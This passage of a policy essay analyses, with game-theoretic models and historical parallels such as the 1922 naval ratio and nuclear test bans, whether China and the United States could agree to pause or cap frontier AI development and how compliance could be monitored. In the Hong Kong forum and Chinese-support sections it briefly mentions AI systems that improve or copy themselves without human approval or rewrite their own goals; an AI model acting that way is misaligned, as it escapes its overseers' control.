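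A larger economy does not automatically let a country dictate terms. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better frontier model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances should matter so little. Bauschard is responding to Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead, but the questions apply equally to Chinese fears of an American one. If a small lead is fairly harmless, both countries have less to lose by compromising, whether Washington gives up its lead or Beijing accepts it.

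A fixed gap in AI could threaten China through its effect on nuclear forces, even if both economies grew at the same rate. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Qi Haotian warns that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear weapons. The weaker side might then feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them. China is more exposed to this danger because it has far fewer warheads than the United States.

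### Whether the leader could exploit its advantage

Washington's commitment problem was that the laggard could not credibly promise to keep a bargain after it had grown stronger. Beijing has a similar worry about a frozen gap, because the United States could sign the deal, keep the better systems and later use them to demand concessions on trade or Taiwan.

Recent history gives Beijing reasons for suspicion. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025), from the American advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, traces American attempts to hold back Chinese science and technology to the sanctions that followed the Tiananmen crackdown in 1989. Anthropic says the task for the United States and its allies now is largely to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese official might reasonably doubt that a country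 with this policy would stop at a freeze.

Under the deal, China could still threaten to resume development. In Gan's model, the time China needs to catch up shrinks during a mutual pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the more Washington risks by provoking China. This should reassure China, even though it alarms the United States, which would have less time to respond.

China's catch-up time shrinks only if China keeps adding compute. If export controls stopped its research capacity from growing, its catch-up time would not shrink, and it would fall further behind in the number of AI systems it could run. Chip controls could therefore remove much of the protection a freeze would give China. This is a stronger objection to Amodei's combination of measures than the claim that the United States never keeps its word.

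### Whether China expects to catch up

Chinese commentators often express confidence. Ma told the Global Times that the United States would not be able to constrain China's progress. Qi cites Stanford's estimate of a 2.7 per cent gap in model performance, and quotes JPMorgan's view that Chinese releases in the summer of 2026 came "close to the US capability frontier". Kulacki reports that some analysts think American restrictions sped up China's progress by forcing it to become self-reliant, though nobody can know how China would have developed without them.

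Leaders of Chinese AI companies have been much less optimistic. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported in January that figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu saw only a slim chance of catching up. At a conference in Beijing, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American computing infrastructure was probably "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours", or 10 to 100 times larger. According to GDN Online, Lin added that serving existing customers probably used up most of his company's compute, while American companies were investing heavily in next-generation research.

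The shortage continued into the summer. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, reports that practitioners put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Chinese companies still trained frontier models mainly on advanced foreign hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad. Amodei wants Washington to close this route. Whether China catches up therefore depends partly on American policy, which Beijing cannot control.

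Each group has a reason to distort its account. State media want to show that sanctions have failed, while company executives may want more money and chips from their government. But the executives know how much compute they have, and their account fits Forethought's estimate. On this evidence, Chinese leaders would be unwise to count on overtaking the United States soon. They could still reject a permanent gap if they expect domestic chip production to improve over 10 or 20 years.

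### Whether the safety case is a pretext

Amodei's motives are mixed, at least in the sense that his proposal would help Anthropic by restricting Chinese access to American chips and models, which would weaken some of its cheapest competitors. He also told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down, so even he saw a tension between the essay's two aims.

The warning may be true even if the motive behind it is mixed. By December there was some evidence against Ma's prediction that no company would slow down. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had also slowed down, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month calendar lag,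 so the delay is a noticeable sacrifice if it affects the whole frontier. But Anthropic used part of the time to protect its model weights from theft, which would also make it harder for China to catch up.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. A government that used safety only as an excuse to protect its lead would have little reason to pause first, so a pause would give Beijing stronger evidence of American sincerity than an essay could.

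The stronger version of the pretext theory treats opposite behaviours as support. Qi's experts attribute both Amodei's call for a slowdown and Johnson's refusal of one to a wish to contain China, so neither is much evidence for the theory. Trump and Johnson were also arguing against a slowdown, which fits badly with the idea that Washington invented a safety scare to freeze China in second place.

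Beijing has better grounds for suspecting the terms of a deal than the sincerity of whoever proposes it. Someone who sincerely believes AI is dangerous may still propose a deal that leaves China worse off than necessary. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), does little to answer this objection. Lifland notes that the essay hardly mentions international coordination and that it says authoritarian states must not build AI first.

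### The Hong Kong forum

Chinese experts answered the second essay on 2 December, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's report of the discussion. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace.

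Both accepted some limits. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong cited civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and wanted companies to report serious incidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the session, warned that leading companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the boundaries they have set for it. The panel agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement.

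Gao's exception overlaps with Amodei's new proposals, which include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. An AI system that redesigns itself could easily exceed its original limits. The disagreement in Hong Kong was therefore mostly about slowing AI in general and who would decide the pace. Xue's warning also complicates Gao's approach, because regulators cannot restrict only the dangerous systems if nobody can identify them in time.

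### Chinese support for limits

Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, met Western colleagues in Beijing in March 2024. Together they called for a red line against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval.

The Tsinghua collection argues at length for cooperation on safety. In it, Xiao Qian argues that no country can handle some AI risks alone, and proposes joint work on safety testing and channels for reporting incidents. Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. Qi Haotian describes how they could "win the race but lose security", though he expects neither side to volunteer concessions on military AI.

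None of these three proposes that China accept a lasting gap. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao says sweeping cooperation frameworks may be unrealistic and prefers to govern risks separately from competition over capabilities. Freezing the gap would tie the two together, because a safety agreement would then settle who stays ahead. Xiao is also one of the academics who told the Global Times that Amodei had commercial motives. Chinese experts can take the danger seriously and still distrust the American proposal, so better evidence of danger might persuade them to support limits but not to accept second place.

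### What China wants from AI

China would lose less from a frozen frontier if its government mainly wants to use AI throughout the economy. Lu Chuanying writes in the Tsinghua collection that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Lu says the United States concentrates on breakthroughs in models, while China treats AI as infrastructure for industry and public administration. A Chinese expert Kulacki heard at a meeting in Tokyo likewise said that the idea of AGI was not driving Party policy.

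According to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026), Gong Ke said in January that the Chinese government's AI Plus plan emphasises adoption over the development of AGI. The plan aims for 70 per cent penetration of AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could pursue these targets during a pause in frontier research if it had enough chips.

The Asia Society found public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models, which suggests that Beijing sees strategic value in frontier AI. Qi Haotian also notes that Xi wants AI to help modernise the armed forces. Chinese priorities could change quickly if a new American model gave the United States an obvious military advantage.

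A focus on applications means that China gives up less in a freeze, because frontier models matter less to its plans. But a government that does not expect AGI soon has less reason to fear a catastrophe, and so less reason to want a deal. In the earlier comparison of beliefs, a country that thinks the risk is small gains by racing even if its rival holds back.

### Japan and the naval ratio

In 1922 Japan accepted a fixed inferiority in battleships and battlecruisers. The Washington Naval Treaty set a tonnage ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, allowing the first two 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. That gave Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage. Its naval planners had wanted 70 per cent, which they considered the minimum for defending home waters against an American fleet.

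Navy minister Katō Tomosaburō accepted the lower figure mainly because he expected an unlimited race to leave Japan worse off. Naval spending already took about a third of the Japanese government's budget, and American industry could build far more ships. The American negotiators also knew, in effect, the worst terms Japan would accept, because codebreakers had read telegrams from Tokyo allowing the Japanese delegation to settle for 60 per cent.

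In return for its concession, Japan also got a promise from the United States and Britain not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. A fleet is weaker far from a well-equipped base, so the promise made the American advantage harder to exploit, and Japan could be fairly secure near home with 60 per cent of the American tonnage. Other countries would have noticed large new fortifications long before they were ready. China might similarly tolerate a gap in AI more easily if a deal restricted the uses it feared most.

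The bargain became less popular in Japan as its limits spread to other ships. A treaty signed in London in 1930 kept Japan close to 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, and opponents in the navy accused the government of overriding its military advisers. That November a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year. In 1934 Japan demanded a common ceiling for all the major navies, and the United States and Britain refused. That December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

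Katō's original forecast was right. In 1940 the US Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70 per cent. Japanese planners estimated in 1941 that their fleet had about 70 per cent of American strength and would fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. This expected decline was one reason Japan attacked in 1941.

For Japan, the hated ratio was better than the race that followed it. But the army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 and the military's growing power in Japanese politics would have made cooperation with the United States harder under any ratio. A freeze that China accepted for sound reasons could also fail later if its leaders came to see it as a humiliation.

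### China and the nuclear treaties

China once faced a treaty that would have kept it behind in nuclear weapons. In the summer of 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. All three already had nuclear weapons, while China was about a year from its first test. In a statement on 31 July, the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud" that would consolidate the three powers' nuclear monopoly. The government proposed that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons instead.

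The suspicion was partly justified. President Kennedy hoped that the treaty would hinder China's nuclear programme, and told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Moscow would take action against it or accept American action. But the treaty also served its stated purpose by greatly reducing radioactive fallout. It is a useful comparison for Amodei's essay because it protected everybody while being partly aimed at one country.

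China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. It never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, though it stopped testing in the atmosphere after 1980. In 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which permits nuclear weapons only for countries that, like China, had tested one before 1967. It signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, shortly after completing a final series of tests, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

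China's decision to sign the complete nuclear test ban in 1996 resembles accepting a permanent gap. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so the ban would preserve a large American advantage in experience. China accepted this because its existing weapons were good enough to deter an attack and further tests would have added little. It had refused to join a test ban in 1963, when a ban would have left it with no deterrent.

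China refuses to limit the number of its warheads while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In 2020 the Chinese diplomat Fu Cong said that China would gladly join arms-reduction talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. China has resisted numerical limits that would keep its arsenal smaller, but it has not made parity a condition of every agreement.

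This history suggests that China might accept a fixed gap in AI once it felt secure despite being behind. Nobody has yet defined an AI equivalent of a nuclear deterrent, but it might be enough for China to be able to protect its nuclear forces and essential networks from American systems. A few hundred warheads can deter a country that has thousands, but a modest level of AI may not remain sufficient if the United States keeps improving its systems or can run many more of them than China can.

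### Why a laggard might want a freeze most

If China expects the gap to widen, refusing a freeze makes its position worse. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A suggests that Beijing might agree partly because it is losing the race and "an enforced tie would be in their favor". A common ceiling would produce a tie, which is more generous to China than a frozen gap. But the same reasoning supports accepting a frozen gap if racing would leave China even further behind.

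In the earlier example, the gap is 20 points now and two more years of racing would raise it to 40. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a probability *p* that racing would instead close the gap completely. The expected gap from racing is then 40 × (1 − *p*). If the harm to China is proportional to the gap, a freeze at 20 is better for China whenever *p* is below 50 per cent.

A large gap may be disproportionately dangerous, because it is more likely to give the leader a decisive advantage. If harm grows with the square of the gap, the harm from a freeze is 20² = 400 and the expected harm from racing is 1,600 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is China's chance of catching up. The freeze is better whenever *p* is below 75 per cent, so a Chinese government with this view should prefer it even if it thought it would probably catch up. Any risk of catastrophe from racing makes the freeze even more attractive.

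If a 20-point gap in AI compounds into a growing gap in power, a 40-point gap should produce one that grows faster. So fear of a frozen gap justifies racing only if Beijing also expects racing to narrow the gap or the United States to break the freeze. Waiting for better terms is also risky, because a freeze negotiated a year later might fix the gap at 30 points.

Ma's remark about leaders who want their rivals to slow down suggests why Beijing might refuse a freeze. Washington probably knows more than Beijing about unreleased American models, and it gains by racing if it expects its lead to grow and by offering a freeze if it expects the lead to shrink. Beijing may therefore take an offer as a sign that the lead is about to shrink, and refuse. Washington could be equally suspicious of a China that was eager to freeze. If both governments cared only about the gap and reasoned this way, neither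 would ever accept the other's offer.

Shared danger can break this deadlock because it gives the leading country a reason to propose a freeze even when its lead is growing. Beijing would then have to judge whether the United States made the offer out of fear of AI or fear of China. The more Beijing suspects a pretext, the more it will treat the offer as evidence that it should keep racing, even if its shortage of chips is causing it to fall behind.

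## Whether any deal is acceptable to both

Both countries could still accept a deal that falls between a common ceiling and a permanently frozen gap. That depends on what each government expects from a race, and a short calculation shows which expectations matter most.

### The bargaining range

Let *q* be the leader's chance of winning a race if there is no catastrophe, *d* the risk of catastrophe in a race, and *e* the risk of catastrophe under a deal. Let *s* be the leader's share of future control, meaning the power and wealth that advanced AI brings. Complete control is worth 1 to a country, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0.

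Racing is worth (1 − *d*)*q* to the leader, and a deal is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore accepts a deal when

*s* ≥ (1 − *d*)*q*/(1 − *e*)

By the same reasoning, the laggard accepts when

1 − *s* ≥ (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*)/(1 − *e*)

In an invented example, the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, a race carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a deal cuts the risk to 5 per cent. Racing is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the leader and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to the laggard. To prefer a deal, the leader needs a share of at least 0.56/0.95, or about 0.59. The laggard needs about 0.15, which leaves at most 0.85 for the leader. Both countries therefore prefer a deal to a race if the leader's share is between 0.59 and 0.85, but the leader would refuse an equal split.

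The width of this range is (*d* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), which does not depend on *q*, so a larger lead moves the range in the leader's favour without narrowing it. If both countries agree on the numbers and a deal reduces the risk at all, the range includes *s* = *q*, the deal that gives each country a share equal to its chance of winning.

The danger of the race determines how much room there is. This table keeps the leader's chance at 80 per cent and the risk under a deal at 5 per cent:

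| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Leader's shares that suit both countries |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| 15% | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.63 to 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.42 to 0.89 |
| 75% | 0.21 to 0.95 |

Roussel and colleagues put the risk at 15 per cent, while Gan uses a lower case of 25 per cent and an upper case of 75 per cent. The risk remaining under a deal may also be higher than 5 per cent. In the scenario behind Gan's upper case, outside safety assessments and government limits only reduce the risk from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent. With those two figures, the range still runs from 0.33 to 0.92.

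Gan also subtracts the cost of monitoring from the value of a deal. If inspections cost each country 0.05 in the invented example, the range shrinks to between 0.64 and 0.80. It disappears once the two countries' combined inspection costs exceed 0.25, the total the deal saves.

Neither a frozen gap nor a common ceiling would fix the value of *s*. The United States would still have far more compute under a common ceiling, so its share of control could be well above half. Under a frozen gap, its share might start near 0.8 and then fall as China added chips. Negotiators would therefore have to bargain over compute and deployment as well as capability to know what share they were agreeing to.

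### When the leader accepts equality

A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning accepts an equal split only if the risk of catastrophe in a race is at least 41 per cent. The threshold was lower in the earlier two-period example, at about 17 per cent for a leader with a 75 per cent chance of winning, because that leader took the whole first-period stake as compensation.

The threshold also falls if a catastrophe is worse than losing the race. So far both outcomes have had a value of 0, although a government would surely prefer a world led by its rival to one in which nobody survived. The next table gives the minimum risk at which the leader accepts equality when a catastrophe has a negative value.

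| Leader's chance of winning | Catastrophe no worse than losing | As bad as complete control is good | Twice as bad as complete control is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% | 11% | 9% |
| 80% | 41% | 21% | 15% |
| 90% | 47% | 25% | 18% |

At a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, an American government with an 80 per cent chance of winning would accept equality only if it thought a catastrophe would be at least twice as bad as complete control would be good. The case for a common ceiling therefore depends on persuading Washington about both how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

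*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also considers whether a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would enter a treaty. As before, an equal agreement is worth 1, and losing or a catastrophe 0. If winning is worth *U*, the leader joins when

0.8 × *U* × (1 − *d*) < 1

The paper suggests that *U* is at most 1.5 and that the risk is at least 10 per cent. At those values racing is worth 1.08, so the leader refuses. It would join if the risk were above 17 per cent, or at any risk if *U* were no more than 1.25. The paper's conclusion that such a leader might still join therefore holds for only part of the range the paper considers plausible.

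The answer depends largely on how ambitious the leading state is. According to the paper, *U* would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and other resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 if they mainly wanted to keep what they had. If *U* is 2, the leader joins only if the risk is above 37.5 per cent. This is close to the 41 per cent in the first calculation, where complete control is also worth twice as much as half control, but the deal itself carries some risk.

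The laggard could get the leader to agree to the treaty by offering concessions. With *U* at 1.5 and a risk of 10 per cent, the concessions need to be worth only 0.08 to the leader. The laggard would then keep 0.92 under the treaty, compared with 0.27 from racing. If *U* is 2, the concessions need to be worth 0.44, which leaves the laggard with 0.56 under the treaty, compared with 0.36 from racing. Above a *U* of about 2.2, no concession can make the treaty acceptable to both, because racing is worth more than the treaty to the two countries combined. These figures assume that the leader gains exactly as much from a concession as the laggard loses.

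### When the two sides disagree about the race

In practice each government would use its own estimates. If they agree about the risks, an acceptable deal exists only when the chances of winning that each gives itself add up to no more than (1 − *e*)/(1 − *d*). This limit is 136 per cent in the invented example, which leaves room for some overconfidence, but only 106 per cent if the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent.

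| Leader's estimate of its own chance | Laggard's estimate of its own chance | Risk in a race | Least the leader accepts | Most the laggard allows the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 30% | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 50% | 30% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 50% | 30% | 0.66 | 0.63 (no deal) |
| 80% | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.72 (no deal) |

In the last row, the laggard overrates its chances of winning by only 10 points, but this is enough to rule out every deal. Doubt about the danger and optimism about winning therefore reinforce each other in making a deal harder to reach.

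*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why such disagreements are likely. AI is harder for governments to count than missiles or aircraft, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A country may also not know that its rival has already broken into its systems. Rendall and colleagues worry that both sides could enter a war expecting to win. The same mistake could make both prefer a race.

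A deal can be acceptable to both governments even if one doubts the danger. Suppose the American government thinks racing and a deal each carry a 5 per cent risk, while China believes the risk from racing is 30 per cent. The United States then demands at least 0.8, and China still prefers to concede up to 0.85. But China would bear nearly all the burden of making both countries safer.

A leader might also believe that a race is dangerous but doubt that a deal would reduce the danger, perhaps because it expects secret and careless development. If it estimates the risk under a deal at 20 per cent instead of 5, the minimum share of control it would accept rises from 0.59 to 0.70. Better inspections could therefore make more deals acceptable even before the two sides discuss how to divide control.

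### Why neither side reveals its limits

Two governments with different information may not reach the same estimates, even though they could in principle do so by sharing what they know. In his 1995 analysis of war, Fearon explained that states have private information about their strength and resolve and can get better terms by misrepresenting it.

Secrecy may also be part of a state's strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders expected to win easily, while Japan's general staff thought its own chances were about even. Japan could not correct the Russians by showing them its plans, because those plans began with a surprise attack on Port Arthur. Similarly, an AI company that demonstrated an unreleased model to prove its country's lead would help rivals copy the model or defend against it.

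In AI negotiations, governments have a further reason to hide how much they fear a catastrophe. In the invented example, a leader that believes the risk is 30 per cent would accept a share of 0.59, while one that believes it is 10 per cent would demand 0.76, so a more worried leader gains by understating its fear.

Suppose the laggard does not know whether the leader is frightened. Either kind of leader would accept a share of 0.76, which leaves the laggard with a payoff of 0.23. Only a frightened leader would accept 0.59, which leaves the laggard with 0.39 if the leader accepts and the racing payoff of 0.14 if it refuses. The lower offer has the higher expected payoff if the laggard puts the chance that the leader is frightened above 36 per cent. If it puts the chance at 50 per cent, it makes the lower offer and expects a race half the time, even though offering 0.76 would certainly prevent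 one.

Public statements are therefore poor evidence of what either government would accept. Officials who dismiss the danger may believe what they say or may be protecting their bargaining position. A government could prove its concern by pausing first, as some advocates of a slowdown want the United States to do. But Beijing would also learn from a US pause that Washington might settle for less.

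### If nobody can share the prize

The calculation assumes that the two countries can divide future control in any proportion. This would not be possible if the first superintelligent system let its owner dominate everyone else. The leader's share would then be either 1 or 0, and in the invented example neither value is within the range acceptable to both countries.

Fearon considered this problem less serious than private information or commitment problems. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* agrees, because countries usually have other issues to trade and could even draw lots for the prize. A lottery that gave the leader a 70 per cent chance of control would have the same expected value as a 70 per cent share, so both countries would prefer it to racing. But a leader that lost the draw would get nothing by honouring the result, while racing would still be worth 0.56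 to it, so the indivisible prize would become a commitment problem.

*The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, lists shared control as another answer to indivisible stakes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes several proposals for a joint international laboratory, which would let countries own the most advanced systems together. Countries could also agree not to build a system that would give one owner complete control. They would then divide the benefits of weaker AI, which are much easier to share.

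### When both sides see a loss

A deal can also fail because of what each government compares it with. In experiments published in 1992, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people typically gave losses about twice as much weight as equal gains, a tendency called loss aversion. Whether someone sees an outcome as a loss depends on a reference point, often what they already have or expect to have.

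The United States is likely to judge a deal against its present lead, while China could judge it against its recent progress. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported in July that major Chinese advances had put more pressure on American rivals. The experts quoted by Qi think Americans are debating a slowdown because they are anxious that China is closing the gap. If China's government expects to keep gaining, it may see a freeze as the loss of a position it has not yet reached.

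Suppose the leader believes it is entitled to a share of 0.8 and the laggard believes it is entitled to 0.4. These claims add up to 1.2, so any deal gives at least one of them less than it claims. If each government gives double weight to any shortfall from its claim, the range of leader's shares that both would accept narrows from 0.59–0.85 to 0.69–0.73. If the laggard instead claims 0.5, no deal is acceptable to both, even though neither country has changed its estimate of the race.

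But loss aversion can also favour a deal, because racing puts at risk what each country already considers its own. If the governments give the same double weight to losing the race and to a catastrophe, the range widens to between 0.53 and 0.90. Reference points block a deal only if officials count a concession as a loss but don't count the dangers of racing as losses too. They might well do so, because a concession is certain and visible, while a catastrophe may never happen.

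There is little direct evidence of how this works in AI races. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fall behind develop AI less safely. Loss aversion could explain that result, but so could the payoffs. A player that always chose safety had an expected score of 5.4 points against a rival that never did, and 59 against one that always did.

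### Payments and shares of later gains

Side payments can make terms outside the range acceptable to both countries. In the invented example, an equal split is worth 0.475 to each country, which is 0.085 less than the leader expects from racing but 0.335 more than the laggard expects. The laggard could therefore transfer 0.085 to the leader and still gain. China, which refines most of the world's rare-earth metals, might offer guaranteed supplies of them or a concession in another dispute.

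Compensation can also go from the leader to the laggard. A deal that gave the leader a share of 0.9 would leave the laggard 0.045 short of its no-deal payoff, and the leader could easily make up the difference. *International Agreements on AI Safety* suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could attract countries behind the frontier, and that leading countries might also benefit by increasing their share of the world market. Giving China access to finished AI services would be safer than giving it advanced chips, which would strengthen its position in any later race.

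Shares of later gains are useful when the two governments disagree about the future. In the belief table, a leader that gives itself a 90 per cent chance demands at least 0.66, while a laggard that gives itself 50 per cent allows the leader at most 0.63, so no fixed share satisfies both. If the laggard's confidence comes from its plans for domestic chips, the two countries could agree on a share of 0.69 for the leader, of which 0.10 would pass to the laggard if its chip production reached a certain level.

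If the leader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of this, it expects to keep 0.67. If the laggard thinks the chance is 70 per cent, it expects to end up with 0.38, slightly more than the 0.37 it needs. Both accept because each relies on its own forecast. But the clause would give the leader a new reason to obstruct the laggard's chip industry, so the deal would also have to restrict export controls.

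### Choosing a point in the range

Even if both countries would accept a range of deals, each prefers the ones that favour it. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their no-deal payoffs. He showed that this rule, called the Nash bargaining solution, is the only one that meets a few conditions, including that no other deal is better for both sides and that parties in identical positions get identical results.

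When both sides value control in proportion to its size, the solution is the middle of the range:

*s* = 1/2 + (1 − *d*)(2*q* − 1)/[2(1 − *e*)]

In the invented example, the leader gets a share of 0.72, and each country gains 0.125 compared with racing. If the risk of catastrophe in a race rises to 75 per cent, the leader's share falls to 0.58. The solution moves closer to an equal split as the race becomes more dangerous, because the leader's better chance of winning is worth less.

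The formula is only as useful as its inputs. A leader that insists it has a 90 per cent chance of winning can claim a share of 0.79, while a laggard that insists the race is even can claim 0.50. Beijing might also object to the principle of rewarding a country for being able to do well without a deal. Even so, with the formula, a compromise between a frozen gap and a common ceiling need not be arbitrary.

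### Why a permanent deal is harder to reach

The length of a deal affects how hard each side bargains. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models negotiations in two phases. Two states first choose between two possible deals, each holding out in the hope that the other will give way. They then have to keep to the deal in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a violation ends cooperation for good.

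When states care more about the future, a lasting agreement is easier to enforce, because they lose more if cooperation ends. But it is also harder to reach, because they will live with the terms for longer and so have more reason to hold out for better ones.

Let *R* be the width of the bargaining range, *g* the difference between the two proposed shares, and *r* the rate at which states discount the future each year. If neither side gives way at once, Fearon's formula implies an average delay, in years, of

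*g*/[*r*(*R* − *g*)]

In the invented example, *R* is 0.26. If the laggard proposes a share of 0.65 for the leader, the leader proposes 0.80, and the discount rate is 10 per cent, the average delay is about 13 years, which would probably be far too long for AI. If the proposals are 0.70 and 0.75 instead, the average delay falls to just over two years. These figures assume that each country receives its no-deal payoff every year while talks continue, so they illustrate the argument and do not predict how long real talks would take.

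Governments that expect the race to end soon care less about distant benefits, as if they had a higher discount rate. At a rate of 50 per cent, the first delay falls from 13 years to less than three. Urgency therefore helps the countries to agree, but it makes an agreement harder to enforce because they have less future cooperation to lose.

Fearon finds some support for the theory in the Cold War. In 1955 John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production indefinitely, and that American bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew an arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to give way first. Some American officials may see the AI race the same way, particularly if they think chip controls will weaken China's position every year.

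A term that makes the gap permanent should produce a long standoff. If a difference of 0.15 in the leader's share is worth 0.15 a year to each country, then at a discount rate of 5 per cent it is worth about 0.29 over two years but 3 if it lasts forever. China would therefore have more than ten times as much to gain by resisting a permanent gap as by resisting a two-year one, and the same ratio would apply to what the United States could gain by insisting on it.

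An unequal deal is also harder to enforce between states of similar power, because the disadvantaged state has more reason to break it. Fearon notes that a weaker state is more willing to tolerate an unequal deal, since it would suffer more without a deal. A deal that froze the US lead might therefore be enforceable while China was well behind, but become harder to enforce as China grew stronger.

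The model allows only two deals, which is an important limitation because real negotiators can usually settle somewhere in between. Fearon acknowledges that theory gives no clear answer when many compromises are possible. If each side knows the least the other will accept, they typically agree at once, but otherwise they may still hold out to prove that they are strong. An obvious compromise can speed up agreement, but in AI the two most obvious terms are equal limits and a freeze at today's positions, which favour different countries.

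An acceptable deal may exist even if the two sides are not bargaining seriously. Fearon expects states that cannot monitor each other to avoid negotiating, discuss monitoring, or sign vague agreements. The US–China agreements of 2026 fit this pattern. SALT I, the first agreement to limit strategic nuclear arms, became possible only after satellites let each superpower count the other's missiles. The main obstacle then became disagreement over which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

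A temporary freeze would lower the stakes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes limits for a fixed period. A new organisation, founded at the start, would then specify the conditions for relaxing them. China would be accepting second place only temporarily, and the United States would not have to agree now to equality later. Finke warns that companies could spend the period preparing to accelerate if they expected the limits to expire. The two governments would also have to bargain again when the period ended, and by then China would probably have more chips and could ask for a larger share.

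## Whether a signed deal would hold

A deal that both governments prefer to racing can still break down before it expires. Once both have stopped, each could gain more by secretly restarting while the other waits. If compute keeps growing during the pause, the later one country restarts, the less time the other has to respond. Gan uses a game-theoretic model to work out how much monitoring a mutual pause needs and how much the two countries would pay for it.

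### The agreement game

Between one review of the agreement and the next, each government either pauses or advances. The payoffs are the same for both countries:

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan values survival at 1 and complete strategic control at 4. A country that advances alone gains complete control; otherwise the two countries share it equally. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. For each country, a mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and advancing while the other pauses is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan chose these values for illustration and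 says that the figures for survival and control are not based on evidence.

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring may let the other country discover a breakout in time to restart its own programme, and both then get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the betrayed country would get only 0.6 by waiting. Restarting recovers control worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2, but adds 0.6 in costs and 0.2 in risk to the country's survival. A country that cared less about control, or feared the race more, might prefer to wait, in which case its threat would not deter a breakout.

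### Monitoring that deters and is worth its price

A country that complies with the deal gets 2.5. One that breaks out gets 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and 3.2 if not. Breaking out is therefore worth less on average than complying if the chance of timely discovery is above (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

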